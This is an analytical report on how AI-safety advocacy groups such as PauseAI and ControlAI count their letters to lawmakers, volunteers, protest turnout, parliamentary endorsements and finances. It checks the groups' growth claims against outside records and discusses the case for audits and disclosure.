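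College graduates were more likely to contact lawmakers, and 25 per cent of Democrats had done so, compared with 19 per cent of Republicans. More than 40 per cent of those who had not made contact believed that lawmakers did not care about their concerns. A group that recruits people who have never written before therefore brings offices messages from people they seldom hear from, although the total number of messages doesn't show how many senders are new.

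### The AI Safety Camp review

Soon after the British AI summit of November 2023, participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, reviewed whether contacting legislators can influence policy. They held ten discussions with current and former congressional staff and spent about 50 hours on research. They concluded that contact is worth the little time it takes, especially when people write personally to undecided members well before a vote. They found that few AI safety groups were then organising such contact, and advised combining it with direct lobbying.

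The paper's case that constituent contact works rests largely on Bergan's two experiments. It describes them as quasi-experimental, which understates their rigor, since the legislators whom constituents contacted were chosen at random. The paper rightly stresses the lack of good studies at the federal level.

According to the survey's summary, fewer than 50 personal messages would be enough in 70 per cent of offices to get an undecided member to take the requested action. Further down, the text says only that 50 messages can prompt the office to consider it. Both versions rest on staff answers to a survey question, and neither shows that 50 letters would win a member's vote.

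The reviewers also suggest that members in competitive districts and newer members respond more to constituents. Bergan and Cole tested both ideas in Michigan and found no significant difference, though their sample could easily have missed a moderate one. Staff support the reviewers' warning that form emails "might be net negative", but the warning fits poorly with the New Hampshire result if the emails there were mostly form letters.

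Their advice on timing is more solid, because it follows from how offices work. According to figures they cite, 66 per cent of offices compile weekly reports on their mail, and these reports often cover only the issues that drew the most messages. Two hundred letters could be left out of every report if they were spread over a year, but might be included in one if they all arrived in the same week.

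### Volume, effort and AI-written mail

PauseAI Global's leaders claim that the effort behind letters and the number of letters both matter more than the prose. The staff surveys support the claim about effort, but the claim about numbers has much weaker support. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argued that a large volume of mail once showed that people cared, because it was costly to produce, but that legislators now have to judge a message by how much they trust its source, because 10,000 emails cost about as much to generate as 100.

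In Cluverius's survey of state legislators, message volume had no effect on their responses to high-salience issues and a negative effect on low-salience ones. This need not contradict the Michigan experiment, where calls helped on a low-salience bill. A legislator may learn something new from the first few calls, while hundreds of matching emails mostly show that someone organized them. Cluverius also measured survey answers, whereas Bergan and Cole measured votes.

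How an email is written also matters more than PauseAI suggests, at least when the politician disagrees with the writer. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials to judge an email about the minimum wage. The officials thought less of writers who disagreed with them, but were more likely to think such a writer understood the issue if the email summarised and cited a study. Claiming to have read a lot helped less. A tool that lets supporters add relevant evidence in their own words might therefore be worth the extra minute it takes to use.

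One letter can stand out where politicians hear almost nothing about AI. A PauseAI Australia volunteer recalled a politician's staff saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Tasmania, a single letter from another volunteer led an MP to offer a meeting.

AI is making such silence less common and individual letters harder to judge. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, increasingly contact lawmakers on constituents' behalf, according to Keeping Pace, a newsletter on Congress and technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that congressional staff use AI to sort constituent mail. A fluent, individually worded email used to be decent evidence that someone had spent half an hour writing it, but a supporter can now produce one in seconds with AI.

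It is also getting harder to hold supporters' attention. According to FiscalNote, organisations using VoterVoice sent their supporters 42 per cent more text messages in 2025 than in 2024, while response to their emails fell, and some are now shifting towards in-person meetings. The evidence about AI is indirect, because it shows that mail is easier to produce and that software handles more of it, but not how much less attention staff give each letter. Neblo warned that badly designed AI systems could give the most weight to the loudest or most automated voices, in which case sending more messages might become more effective again.

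### Which contacts to count separately

A single total of messages combines actions that staff rate very differently. A group could count most of these actions separately with the software it already has.

| Kind of contact | What to record |
|---|---|
| Meetings, including those at PauseAI's lobbying conferences | Number of constituents present, and whether they met the lawmaker or staff |
| Phone calls | Calls that reached a person or voicemail, separately from clicks on a phone number |
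| Messages the sender wrote or substantially edited | Share of the text that differs from the template, and whether the tool offered AI drafting |
| Unedited form messages | Number of people as well as messages |
| Petition signatures | Signers in each district, separately from messages |
| Contacts from outside the lawmaker's area | A separate total, since many offices discard them |

For every kind of contact, the group should also publish how many offices heard from at least one constituent and how many heard from ten or more in the same week. The first count stays the same if 1,000 new messages all go to offices that supporters have already contacted.

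## Sustained volunteering and protest turnout

The clearest published figure for how many people do sustained work, such as running a local group or organising a march, comes from PauseAI UK. In June 2026 its director, Joseph Miller, estimated that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, not counting time at events, and that perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably take part in an event or activity when asked.

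### What a volunteer costs

PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year on staff and activities. That is £5,000 for each of the 20 volunteers, or £1,000 for each of the 100. If the 20 are not among the 100, the cost is about £830 for each of the 120 people.

These are averages, so they don't show what it would cost to gain one more volunteer. The next ten might cost almost nothing if the existing staff could manage them, or tens of thousands of pounds if they needed another organiser. Some of the 100 would probably have volunteered even without paid staff, as people do in other countries.

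The cost per volunteer also doesn't measure the cost per unit of impact, because the same budget pays for lobbying. Miller believes three MPs used PauseAI UK's notes in speeches during a parliamentary debate on AI safety. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled the group's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. If the group gave up this work to recruit more volunteers, its cost per volunteer would fall, but it might well achieve less. Calculating a cost per unit of impact would require choosing an outcome, such as a change in the law, and estimating how much more likely the group had made it.

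If the 20 volunteers each gave three hours a month, they would contribute 720 hours a year, or one hour for every £139 of the budget. Hiring someone to do 720 hours of office work would cost much less. Volunteers are more valuable where they can do things that staff can't, such as meeting an MP as a constituent or bringing friends to a protest.

ControlAI's 2,000 supporters who have agreed to give five minutes a week would provide about 720 hours a month if they all did so. That is twelve times the minimum from PauseAI UK's 20 volunteers, but some work, such as founding a local group, can't be done five minutes at a time.

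PauseAI Global had agreed to fund PauseAI UK only until the end of June 2026. By 11 June, the British chapter had raised about £5,000 from its own appeal, enough to last less than three weeks.

### The odds of reaching 10,000

Miller hopes that PauseAI UK will one day have 10,000 "highly dedicated volunteers", with 20 in each MP's constituency, although 20 in each of the 650 constituencies would be 13,000. He gave the group about a 20 per cent chance of reaching 10,000 with its current funding and staff before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. With ten staff, he thought the chance would be about 50 per cent.

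For this forecast, he redefined a dedicated volunteer as someone who gives five hours a month, including time at events. This definition requires more hours than the 20 must give, but it is easier to meet because time at events counts. Someone who spent an afternoon at a march and an evening at a local meeting would count towards the 10,000 but not the 20. Some of the 100 who turn up when asked may already meet this definition.

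Going from 20 volunteers to 10,000 takes about nine doublings, and from 100 it takes nearly seven. If the number doubled every seven months, the rate Miller gave for protests, that would take a little over five years from 20 or a little under four from 100. But he gave a volunteer count for only one date, so there is no evidence of how fast the number has been growing. The forecast is also hard to check along the way because he preferred to measure the time available by AI progress instead of in years, since he expects public concern to rise with AI's capabilities.

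### Whether protests double every seven months

Attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months, according to Miller, who describes the growth as "(very) roughly exponential". Only Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Another was planned for 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding an AI summit, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023).

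Michaël Trazzi, whose documentary the group had screened in Parliament, questioned the claim in a comment on PauseAI UK's review of its year. He estimated that about 20, 20, 40 and 150 people had demanded a pause at four protests, apparently those of November 2023, May 2024, June 2025 and February 2026. Elsewhere in the comment, he suggested that the June 2025 protest had drawn closer to 75 people, after more than 100 had signed up.

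The February 2026 march went past the offices of several AI companies near King's Cross in London. PauseAI (2026) announced that "more than 300" people took part. Transformer's report, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, estimated 300 at the march's peak. Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI UK, put the day's total at 500, including people at an assembly afterwards. Trazzi's figure of 150 is half of 300, based on Miller's statement that the two groups were equally represented.

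Larger protests have taken place since. On 21 November 2026, about 1,000 people marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. Mills (2026) gives the same number in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

| Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
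| November 2023 | About 20 | Trazzi |
| May 2024 | About 20 | Trazzi |
| February 2025 | Unusually low, no number given | Trazzi |
| Google DeepMind, June 2025 | About 40, or perhaps 75 | Trazzi |
| King's Cross, 28 February 2026 | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer, with the 500 from Pull the Plug |
| Downing Street, 15 September 2026 | No count found | |
| BBC to Downing Street, 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS and Mills |

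The doubling time is the number of months between two protests divided by the number of times attendance doubled. Growth from 20 people to 300 is a fifteenfold increase, or about 3.9 doublings. Over the 28 months from November 2023 to February 2026, that gives a doubling time of 7.2 months. The result depends on the February 2026 count and the choice of starting point.

| Count for February 2026 | Doubling time from November 2023 | From May 2024 | Best fit to Trazzi's four dates |
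|---|---|---|---|
| 150, PauseAI's share | 9.6 months | 7.4 months | 10.0 months |
| 300, PauseAI's estimate | 7.2 months | 5.5 months | 7.7 months |
| 500, Pull the Plug's estimate | 6.0 months | 4.6 months | 6.6 months |

Miller's doubling time of seven months therefore fits his estimate of the crowd, but the figures in the table are consistent with anywhere from about five to ten months. The figure of 500 is the least suitable because it covers a whole day and the earlier numbers probably don't. Starting from the two-person protest would give a doubling time of less than five months, mainly because almost any later crowd is many times larger than two.

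### The objections and Miller's replies

Trazzi mainly objected that the February march combined two groups' supporters, while the 227 online sign-ups were PauseAI UK's alone. Comparing 227 sign-ups with 300 marchers made it look as though more people had come than had registered. Miller accepted that 300 might overstate the trend but thought 150 was a bit too low, since many people had come for both groups. He also said that PauseAI's sign-ups alone had followed a similar trend.

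One marcher guessed, partly from the online sign-ups, that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. That would mean 75 of the marchers were PauseAI supporters, and would lengthen the doubling time since November 2023 to nearly 15 months. But Miller said that PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug. He was better placed to know, although he was also citing the growth to raise money.

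Trazzi also pointed out that turnout had not grown between November 2023 and May 2024, and that it had been surprisingly low in February 2025. Miller replied that he had been busy that February and had put far less work into the protest. He added that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests was always strongly correlated with the work put into organising them.

This explains the low figure, but it also weakens the case for an exponential trend. Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK around June 2025, so some of the later growth probably came from having a nearly full-time organiser. The group can't repeat that change every seven months without hiring many more people.

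Miller eventually said he had used the seven-month figure only to show that protests were growing at an accelerating rate. But in one of the two futures he had described for PauseAI UK, protests double every seven months and lead to a march of a million people. Starting from 300 people, doubling alone would take until late 2032 to reach a million, after nearly twelve doublings. Miller's scenario gets there sooner because an AI catastrophe brings out huge numbers of new protesters. Trazzi put the chance of the whole scenario at about 0.5 per cent. Miller thought this was too low, partly because a catastrophe would make the government much more likely to respond.

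The November march was a good test of the trend because it took place after the argument was made. At a doubling time of seven months, about 710 people would have come, and about 1,000 did. The doubling time was about five months measured from the earlier turnout of 300, and 6.5 months measured from the 20 people of November 2023. In June, Miller had also set a target of a protest at least twice as large as February's, probably within six months. The November march comfortably met that target if the count is roughly right.

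Mills cites PauseAI's description of the march as its largest, so the figure of 1,000 may well be PauseAI's estimate too. CiudadCCS could have taken its number from the same source, in which case both reports repeat a single estimate.

The growth may also have been sudden. In September, news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of extinction from people inside the industry brought the "tens of thousands" of sign-ups that Foot reported within days. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked that month's Downing Street protest to an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the risk. Miller told Foot that growth had been fairly steady for three years until everything changed in a week. A smooth curve drawn through February and November hides that change and poorly predicts what will happen when the news moves on.

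Foot does not specify what the tens of thousands signed up for. If there were at least 20,000 and all lived within reach of London, the 1,000 marchers in November would be at most 5% of them. In February, PauseAI UK had 227 sign-ups for its march and about 150 marchers, or about two-thirds of the number who signed up. Signing up for a march on a particular Saturday is evidently a much better sign that someone will attend than registering support during a week of alarming news.

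### How organisers and police count crowds

An organiser can count a crowd of 40 one by one. For a march of several hundred, they can stand at a fixed point and count people as they pass. If 60 people pass each minute for five minutes, the march has about 300 people. For a stationary crowd, the usual method is to multiply the area it fills by the number of people per square metre. A crowd filling 300 square metres would contain 300 people at one per square metre and 600 at two, so a small error in judging density can double the estimate.

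A Metropolitan Police spokesperson told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that the force works out crowd sizes by combining drone, helicopter and CCTV footage with estimates of density. The force used this method to estimate that about 60,000 people attended a London rally that others had claimed drew millions. The spokesperson said it was not unusual for police and organisers' estimates to differ significantly.

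PauseAI UK's totals tend to count the most people present at one time, not everyone who joined at some point. Miller said the February march was the first where it was basically impossible to see everybody at once, and called the figure of 300 highly uncertain. One participant also estimated 300 himself, and thought the true number was probably between 200 and 500. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 could also be correct, since it includes people who came for only part of the day.

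In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group recalled marching that day "with thousands of other people". Her claim is much harder to explain, because even 2,000 would be four times the higher of the two organisers' estimates.

Even a reliable headcount doesn't establish what people were marching for. On 5 December 2026, two weeks after PauseAI's march, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people along a similar route, according to Mills. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for regulation and democratic oversight of AI, and listed concerns from surveillance to data centres, but did not ask for a pause. Adding those marchers to PauseAI's total would overstate support for a pause. The February crowd was similarly mixed and, according to Transformer, included illustrators who feared for their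 livelihoods, people worried about water use, and a computing graduate worried about extinction.

Marches in San Francisco reportedly drew about 200 people in March 2026 and about 400 in July, but two protests are not enough to establish a trend. More than 100 people joined the November demonstration at Anthropic's headquarters. The lower turnout doesn't show that support had fallen since July, because the demonstration took place on a Thursday and some participants risked arrest.

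### Conferences, meetings and local groups

Attending a conference for several days takes more commitment than joining a Saturday march. About 60 volunteers from around the world attended PauseAI's first conference, in London in June 2025, according to PauseAI UK. The second, in Brussels in February 2026, consisted of two days of training followed by a public event in the European Parliament. PauseAI UK's account of it does not include an attendance figure.

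PauseAI US held a conference in Washington in April 2026. Its organising director arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people, and some also visited offices without an appointment. One participant attended four meetings over two days, some of them with others from his state, so adding up each person's meetings would count some meetings more than once. The number of different offices visited would be a better total, but PauseAI US does not seem to have published it.

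The count of 60 meetings understates the effort involved. Participants travelled from as far away as Alaska and Idaho and attended a lobbying workshop before going to Congress. The organisers encouraged them to follow up after each meeting. Counting the participants who contacted the same office again within three months would show how many did.

The best evidence that conferences lead to further work comes from individual cases. PauseAI UK reports that after the London event, the German chapter organised a petition that 150 professors signed, and one participant initiated and paid for the conference in Brussels. Several people who went to Brussels later met their own members of the European Parliament, and one volunteer who attended left his job and began working for PauseAI full-time without pay. These are substantial commitments, but organisers tend to remember their successes. A more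 informative measure would be how many of the 60 people in London were still volunteering when the Brussels conference took place eight months later.

PauseAI Germany seems to have the most systematic approach to local groups. PauseAI Global's leaders say that the German chapter first looks for a local leader among its volunteers or in existing AI safety communities. A full-time volunteer then plans the group's first event, travels to the city and helps with leaflets and online publicity. After the event, the group joins a monthly call with other local groups, and the national chapter adds it to a table of performance indicators.

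The national chapter also offers topics and activities for meetings, copies local experiments that work, and tries to keep a group going if its leader leaves. PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that groups have sometimes ended when one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away. The German table could show how often that happens, but the chapter does not appear to have published it.

PauseAI US told participants in Washington that it hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 during 2026. By May it was advertising that it had founded more than 50. Some of those had probably closed or become inactive, unless it had started 20 groups within weeks.

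### Whether volunteers stay

None of these groups seems to have published a retention rate, the share of newcomers still active after, for example, three or six months. PauseAI says one purpose of its digital teams is to retain volunteers, and it holds a welcome call for new members every fortnight. Most roles it advertises last three months and take two to five hours a week. That is about 9 to 22 hours a month, several times the threshold for PauseAI UK's group of 20. The end of each term would be a natural time to record who stays on.

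Protest turnout doesn't measure retention, because the 1,000 marchers in November could have included all 300 people from February or none of them.

Retention figures are lacking, but research on other movements offers some guide to who is likely to stay. McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign in Mississippi, used the application forms of 720 participants and 239 people who withdrew. Everyone had completed the form before the summer, so taking part could not have influenced their answers.

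On the form, the organisers asked each applicant to list at least ten people to keep informed of the applicant's activities. McAdam searched those names for other applicants to record who knew whom. The participants had more of these ties, had more experience of activism and belonged to more organisations.

McAdam did not assign friends to people at random, so the participants may have differed in other ways. Volunteering for one dangerous summer is also different from volunteering for years. He surveyed both groups about two decades after the campaign and found that those who had gone to Mississippi were still more politically active than those who had withdrawn. Their experiences that summer may have caused some of the difference.

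A large share of PauseAI UK's members are new to grassroots campaigning. Miller sees this as a strength because it interests journalists and makes the group more appealing to people who are not very political. McAdam's results suggest that inexperienced members could also be less likely to turn up when more is at stake. The group's social events may help, since they give newcomers the personal ties that McAdam found among participants. Miller credits these events with keeping people involved for months and years, though he gives no figures.

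Han studied what organisations do with people after they join, comparing an association for environmentalists with one for doctors. She paired chapters in similar settings that differed in how many people they involved, and followed them for about two years through observation, interviews and surveys. In some of the less active chapters, a few "lone wolves" did most of the work. Leaders of the most active chapters combined mobilising with organising, which meant putting volunteers in teams and coaching them.

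The comparison can't fully establish that these practices made the chapters active, because a chapter that already has capable volunteers can hand over responsibility more easily. Han's later field experiments with civic associations, published in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016), provide stronger evidence for part of her argument. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the association had first built a relationship with them.

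In Han's terms, Miller was nearly a lone wolf when he ran the British chapter largely by himself. The 100 people who come when asked are mostly evidence of mobilising, while the 20 who work behind the scenes are better evidence of organising. If the 100 grew to 1,000 and the 20 stayed at 20, PauseAI UK could hold bigger marches but would have few people to look after the newcomers. PauseAI Global's leaders already say that, across the federation, people are arriving faster than the organisation can take them in.

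PauseAI UK could calculate retention from Catalyse, its new online platform, where volunteers choose tasks and record progress on projects. It would need to check how many of the people who joined in a given month were active in their third and sixth months. The people who signed up during the alarm of September 2026 would be particularly useful to follow, and their checks would fall in December 2026 and March 2027.

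## Outside comparisons, public filings and the lack of audits

In 2026, lgonza and a co-author published the fullest outside assessment of any of these groups, comparing ControlAI's UK parliamentary work with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that more funding for this work would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Public records can confirm some of the figures behind that conclusion but contain very little about any group's mailing list or volunteers.

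### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that the UK should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. lgonza and their co-author date the campaign from December 2024, which they count as 16 months. They estimate that about three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees worked directly on it.

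For each of the eight campaigns, the assessment gives the number of endorsements, the time taken, the number of staff and a judgement of how much the campaign asked of a politician. It also lists advantages at launch, such as founders who already knew MPs. Two of the campaigns are little help in judging how quickly a campaign can win support in Parliament, because Greenpeace sought pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign sought them from local councillors. The rates below for the other six are calculated from the assessment's totals and staff estimates.

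| Campaign | What politicians did | Endorsers | Endorsers per year | Per year for each parliamentary employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a campaign statement | 125 MPs, peers and devolved members | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | Signed a pledge | 87 MPs | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Backed the bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 45 | 22–45 |
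| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 MPs | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | Signed open letters | About 50 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, on international development | Joined all-party groups | Over 375 parliamentarians | 9 | 1–2 |

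ControlAI did well on these figures, especially for a group with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar cause. lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI started, the US congressman Ted Lieu. They also conclude that ControlAI recruited more lawmakers per employee than Zero Hour, but this is true only if Zero Hour had more than about 1.4 parliamentary staff, and they estimate that it had one to two.

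Counting only MPs changes the ranking considerably. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or about 35 a year, which is the same rate as Zero Hour and well under half that of the People's Pledge. For each parliamentary employee, ControlAI recruited about 12 MPs a year, compared with 17 to 35 for Zero Hour and 17 to 29 for the People's Pledge. Peers can start debates and amend bills, so excluding them is harsh on ControlAI. The case for excluding the 32 devolved members is stronger, because they have no vote at Westminster, where binding regulation would have to pass. Excluding only the devolved members lowers ControlAI's rate from 94 a year to 70.

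The signing rate also depends on the campaign's start date. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) that ControlAI began asking parliamentarians to sign in September 2024 and briefed them systematically from November. She leads that work, so she is probably right. A September start makes the campaign 20 months long and lowers the rate to 75 signatories a year, below that of the People's Pledge.

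One percentage in the assessment also appears to be wrong. lgonza and the co-author say that ControlAI signed up 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, while the Palestine Solidarity Campaign reached 6.8 per cent of councillors. But ControlAI's 125 signatories are 8.9 per cent of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the Commons and Lords alone. Adding the devolved legislatures' 279 seats lowers the share to about 7.4 per cent. The 93 Westminster signatories are about 6.6 per cent of the two chambers.

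lgonza and the co-author think ControlAI asks a lot of politicians, though this is also debatable. In support of their view, García Martínez recalls staffers and MPs warning that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". But the government had already promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP who signs is asking ministers to keep their word. Signing a parliamentary motion or joining an all-party group is probably a smaller commitment than signing the statement, and backing a specific bill may be a larger one, and a single count of endorsements doesn't show these differences.

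### How far the comparison can be trusted

The people who assessed ControlAI have declared ties to it, including shared membership of Torchbearer Community, which claims part of the credit for ControlAI's work. Torchbearer lists among its own achievements 140,000 messages to lawmakers, sent "along with ControlAI" through a tool called MicroCommit. Most of these are presumably also among the 160,000 messages that ControlAI reports.

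The assessors chose the eight campaigns for variety, and describe all of them as well known and relatively successful. This makes the comparison fairly demanding, which counts in ControlAI's favour. But because the set includes no failed or obscure campaigns, the comparison can't show how often a team of three collects 100 signatures. The assessors also knew ControlAI's results when they picked the other campaigns, and a different eight might have produced a different ranking.

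Their conclusion about funding goes well beyond this evidence. They compare staff numbers but not budgets, and don't estimate how much a signature reduces the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that signatures are not policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act 2008 and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum, while ControlAI had two debates and an amendment that MPs had not yet considered.

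lgonza and the co-author think ControlAI was clearly the main reason parliamentarians spoke out, since nothing comparable had happened in other countries. That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because Britain also differed in other ways. It had hosted the 2023 AI summit, for example. García Martínez herself names two outside causes of growing interest: visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes, and the pace of AI development.

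The assessors published their work hoping for criticism. Nobody had commented on it by June 2026, and no replies seem to have appeared by late October.

### Whether the meetings and signatures add up

According to lgonza and the co-author, the 125 signatories came from more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 first meetings with unconvinced politicians would have produced about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so must have come some other way.

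The figures are compatible because the conversion rate leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. Constituents' emails account for perhaps 5 to 10 of the 47, and introductions probably explain many of the rest. García Martínez writes that once ControlAI had 40 to 50 supporters, those supporters began introducing their colleagues, and interest spread among parliamentarians.

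Her own figures have a similar gap. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. If 48.5 per cent of these had led to a signature, ControlAI would have had about 68, but it already had more than 100. The gap is widest for the devolved legislatures, whose members made up 22 per cent of her sample, or about 31 briefings. If half had signed, ControlAI would have had about 15 devolved signatories, but by May it had 32.

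Her total does fit ControlAI's other reports. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts over 200 parliamentarians briefed across all countries, about 50 of them in Canada and Germany. That leaves about 150 for the UK and the United States.

Another group deciding whether to copy ControlAI would also need to know how many politicians turned down a meeting. ControlAI says it began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. If that means all 1,700 or so, roughly one in ten of them accepted a meeting, and fewer than one in twenty of them signed after one. These rates are a much more useful guide to the work involved than the 48.5 per cent signing rate among those who accepted a meeting.

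The signatures also came in more slowly in 2026. Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that ControlAI had announced passing 100 supporters in the second week of December 2025. It added about 25 in the next five months, or five a month, compared with about eight a month over the previous year. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The signature count doesn't support that. However, ControlAI was by then also asking lawmakers to back a prohibition, and the count doesn't include speeches that existing supporters give in favour of one.

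### Records of lawmakers and lobbying

ControlAI names its supporters on its website, so this is the easiest of its figures to check. A politician listed without having signed would have good reason to complain. In mid-May 2026 the page had 120 different names: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members, with one MP listed twice. The five missing people were therefore all from Westminster. They may have signed without agreeing to appear online, or ControlAI may not have added them yet.

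A list of politicians goes out of date at every election. Of the 125 lawmakers counted on 5 May, 25 were members of the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which held elections two days later, and any who stood down or lost are no longer lawmakers. The Conservative Environment Network dropped from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 general election.

Parliament's records confirm what lawmakers said and tabled. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, one of ControlAI's supporters, tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The record lists their names but doesn't show who persuaded them. PauseAI UK's influence is also hard to verify. It claimed that a memo to all MPs before a debate had put it in a strong position to work with them on amendments, and a commenter asked how it knew this.

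British ministers publish their meetings with outside organisations. lgonza and a co-author used these disclosures to count at least 530 meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Outsiders can check these numbers, but MPs don't have to publish their meetings, so no official record covers ControlAI's 160. Britain's lobbying register doesn't cover ControlAI because it only includes consultants who act for clients, and ControlAI uses its own staff.

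American lobbying reports list a group's spending, its topics and whether it contacted the House or the Senate, but not the members it met. Canada requires registered lobbyists to name the federal MPs and senators they arrange to speak to. ControlAI says one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and anyone could compare that figure with the monthly reports it files in Canada.

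### Accounts and tax returns

PauseAI US had revenue of $288,000 and expenses of $249,000 in 2024, according to its tax return as summarised by Lucidodata, a website that republishes data on American non-profits. It reported five officers and board members, all unpaid. The standard return also has a line for the number of volunteers, but groups can give an estimate, and the tax authority doesn't check the figure against attendance records. American non-profits can take more than ten months after the end of their financial year to file, so the figures can be out of date by the time they appear.

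PauseAI UK has been a limited company since December 2023. Small British companies can file little more than a balance sheet, and most need no audit. The chapter was spending about £100,000 a year, but its accounts may leave out most of this because, according to Miller, PauseAI Global had paid all its staff costs and other expenses.

That money should appear in the accounts of Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global. PauseAI's *Legal information* promises a first annual report after the financial year that ended on 31 December 2025. The report would partly test the leaders' statement that PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. For the foundation's activities, the page refers readers to lists of protests and media appearances, and its only figure of its own is an average of 100 messages a day on Discord. That average is a better measure of activity than the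 number of accounts, but ten people could send that many messages.

Even a full financial audit of all three organisations would not check their audience and volunteer figures. A financial auditor examines bank statements, invoices and payroll to decide whether the accounts are fair, and has no reason to count email addresses or ask volunteers how many hours they gave. Newspapers have long hired independent bodies to verify their circulation because advertisers did not trust publishers' own numbers. A campaign group could similarly pay an accountant to test two or three of its figures, which would cost less than an audit.

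### Official petitions

Parliamentary petition sites come closest to providing an outside count of supporters. In September 2025, a petition backed by PauseAI Australia was open for 30 days on the website of Australia's House of Representatives and received 168 signatures. It called for a law requiring independent safety evaluations of all future frontier AI systems, and for Australia to promote a treaty to pause their development.

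The parliament ran the count, so the group could not inflate it. The total is small, but it is more than twice the 70 newsletter subscribers PauseAI Australia celebrated four months later, so most signers were probably not on its list. In December, the minister declined to commit to either demand and pointed to voluntary measures.

In the same month, PauseAI Australia reported that its volunteers' emails and a question at a public meeting had prompted five politicians to sign a statement on superintelligence. The signatures are public, but the explanation for them comes from the group itself. If the group is right, a handful of people won more public commitments by approaching politicians individually than 168 people did by signing a petition.

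### What funders have checked

No funder or charity evaluator seems to have published a review of these groups' subscriber, message or volunteer records. Abramovitch and Chen's estimates covered video channels, and the Torchbearer comparison covered lawmakers. Large donors may well ask to see the records privately, but a grant is not evidence that they did.

Small donors have less information. In its Manifund appeal, PauseAI UK says it aims to turn loose public concern into a focused political force and has around three months' money left. Its bank statements could confirm how much money it has, but checking whether it is achieving its aim would require figures for how many concerned people became active and how long they stayed.

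When PauseAI Global appealed for money in mid-2026, nobody who replied asked how many of its "thousands of supporters and volunteers" were volunteers. Most argued about strategy. One had held back from donating mainly because the group doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies develop the most advanced AI.

One reader, who had taken part in the event, did challenge a result that a financial audit could not have checked. PauseAI Global's leaders had written that people who joined the London march in February out of concern about present harms came to support a pause of their own accord at the assembly afterwards. The participant denied this, saying that each table had listed its worries, someone had read out a combined list, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

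### Arguments over disclosure

Groups that demand outside scrutiny of AI companies have a particular reason to accept it themselves. PauseAI Australia's petition called for independent evaluations because developers' own assurances are not enough, and a sceptical donor could say the same about a group's account of its own size. PauseAI Global also wants politicians to be able to count its supporters, and a politician may reasonably ask how it counted them. Groups would also learn from each other's figures. ControlAI's rate of refused meetings, for example, would help a new chapter decide how many MPs to write to.

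Cost is a serious objection for the smaller groups. A £5,000 accountant's fee would be a twentieth of PauseAI UK's annual budget.

Membership lists also raise privacy concerns because they reveal people's political opinions, which British and European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights group, to hand over its members' names. Members identified earlier had lost their jobs and been threatened. Publishing only totals avoids most of this risk. A group could write "fewer than ten" for a small district where the total might identify someone.

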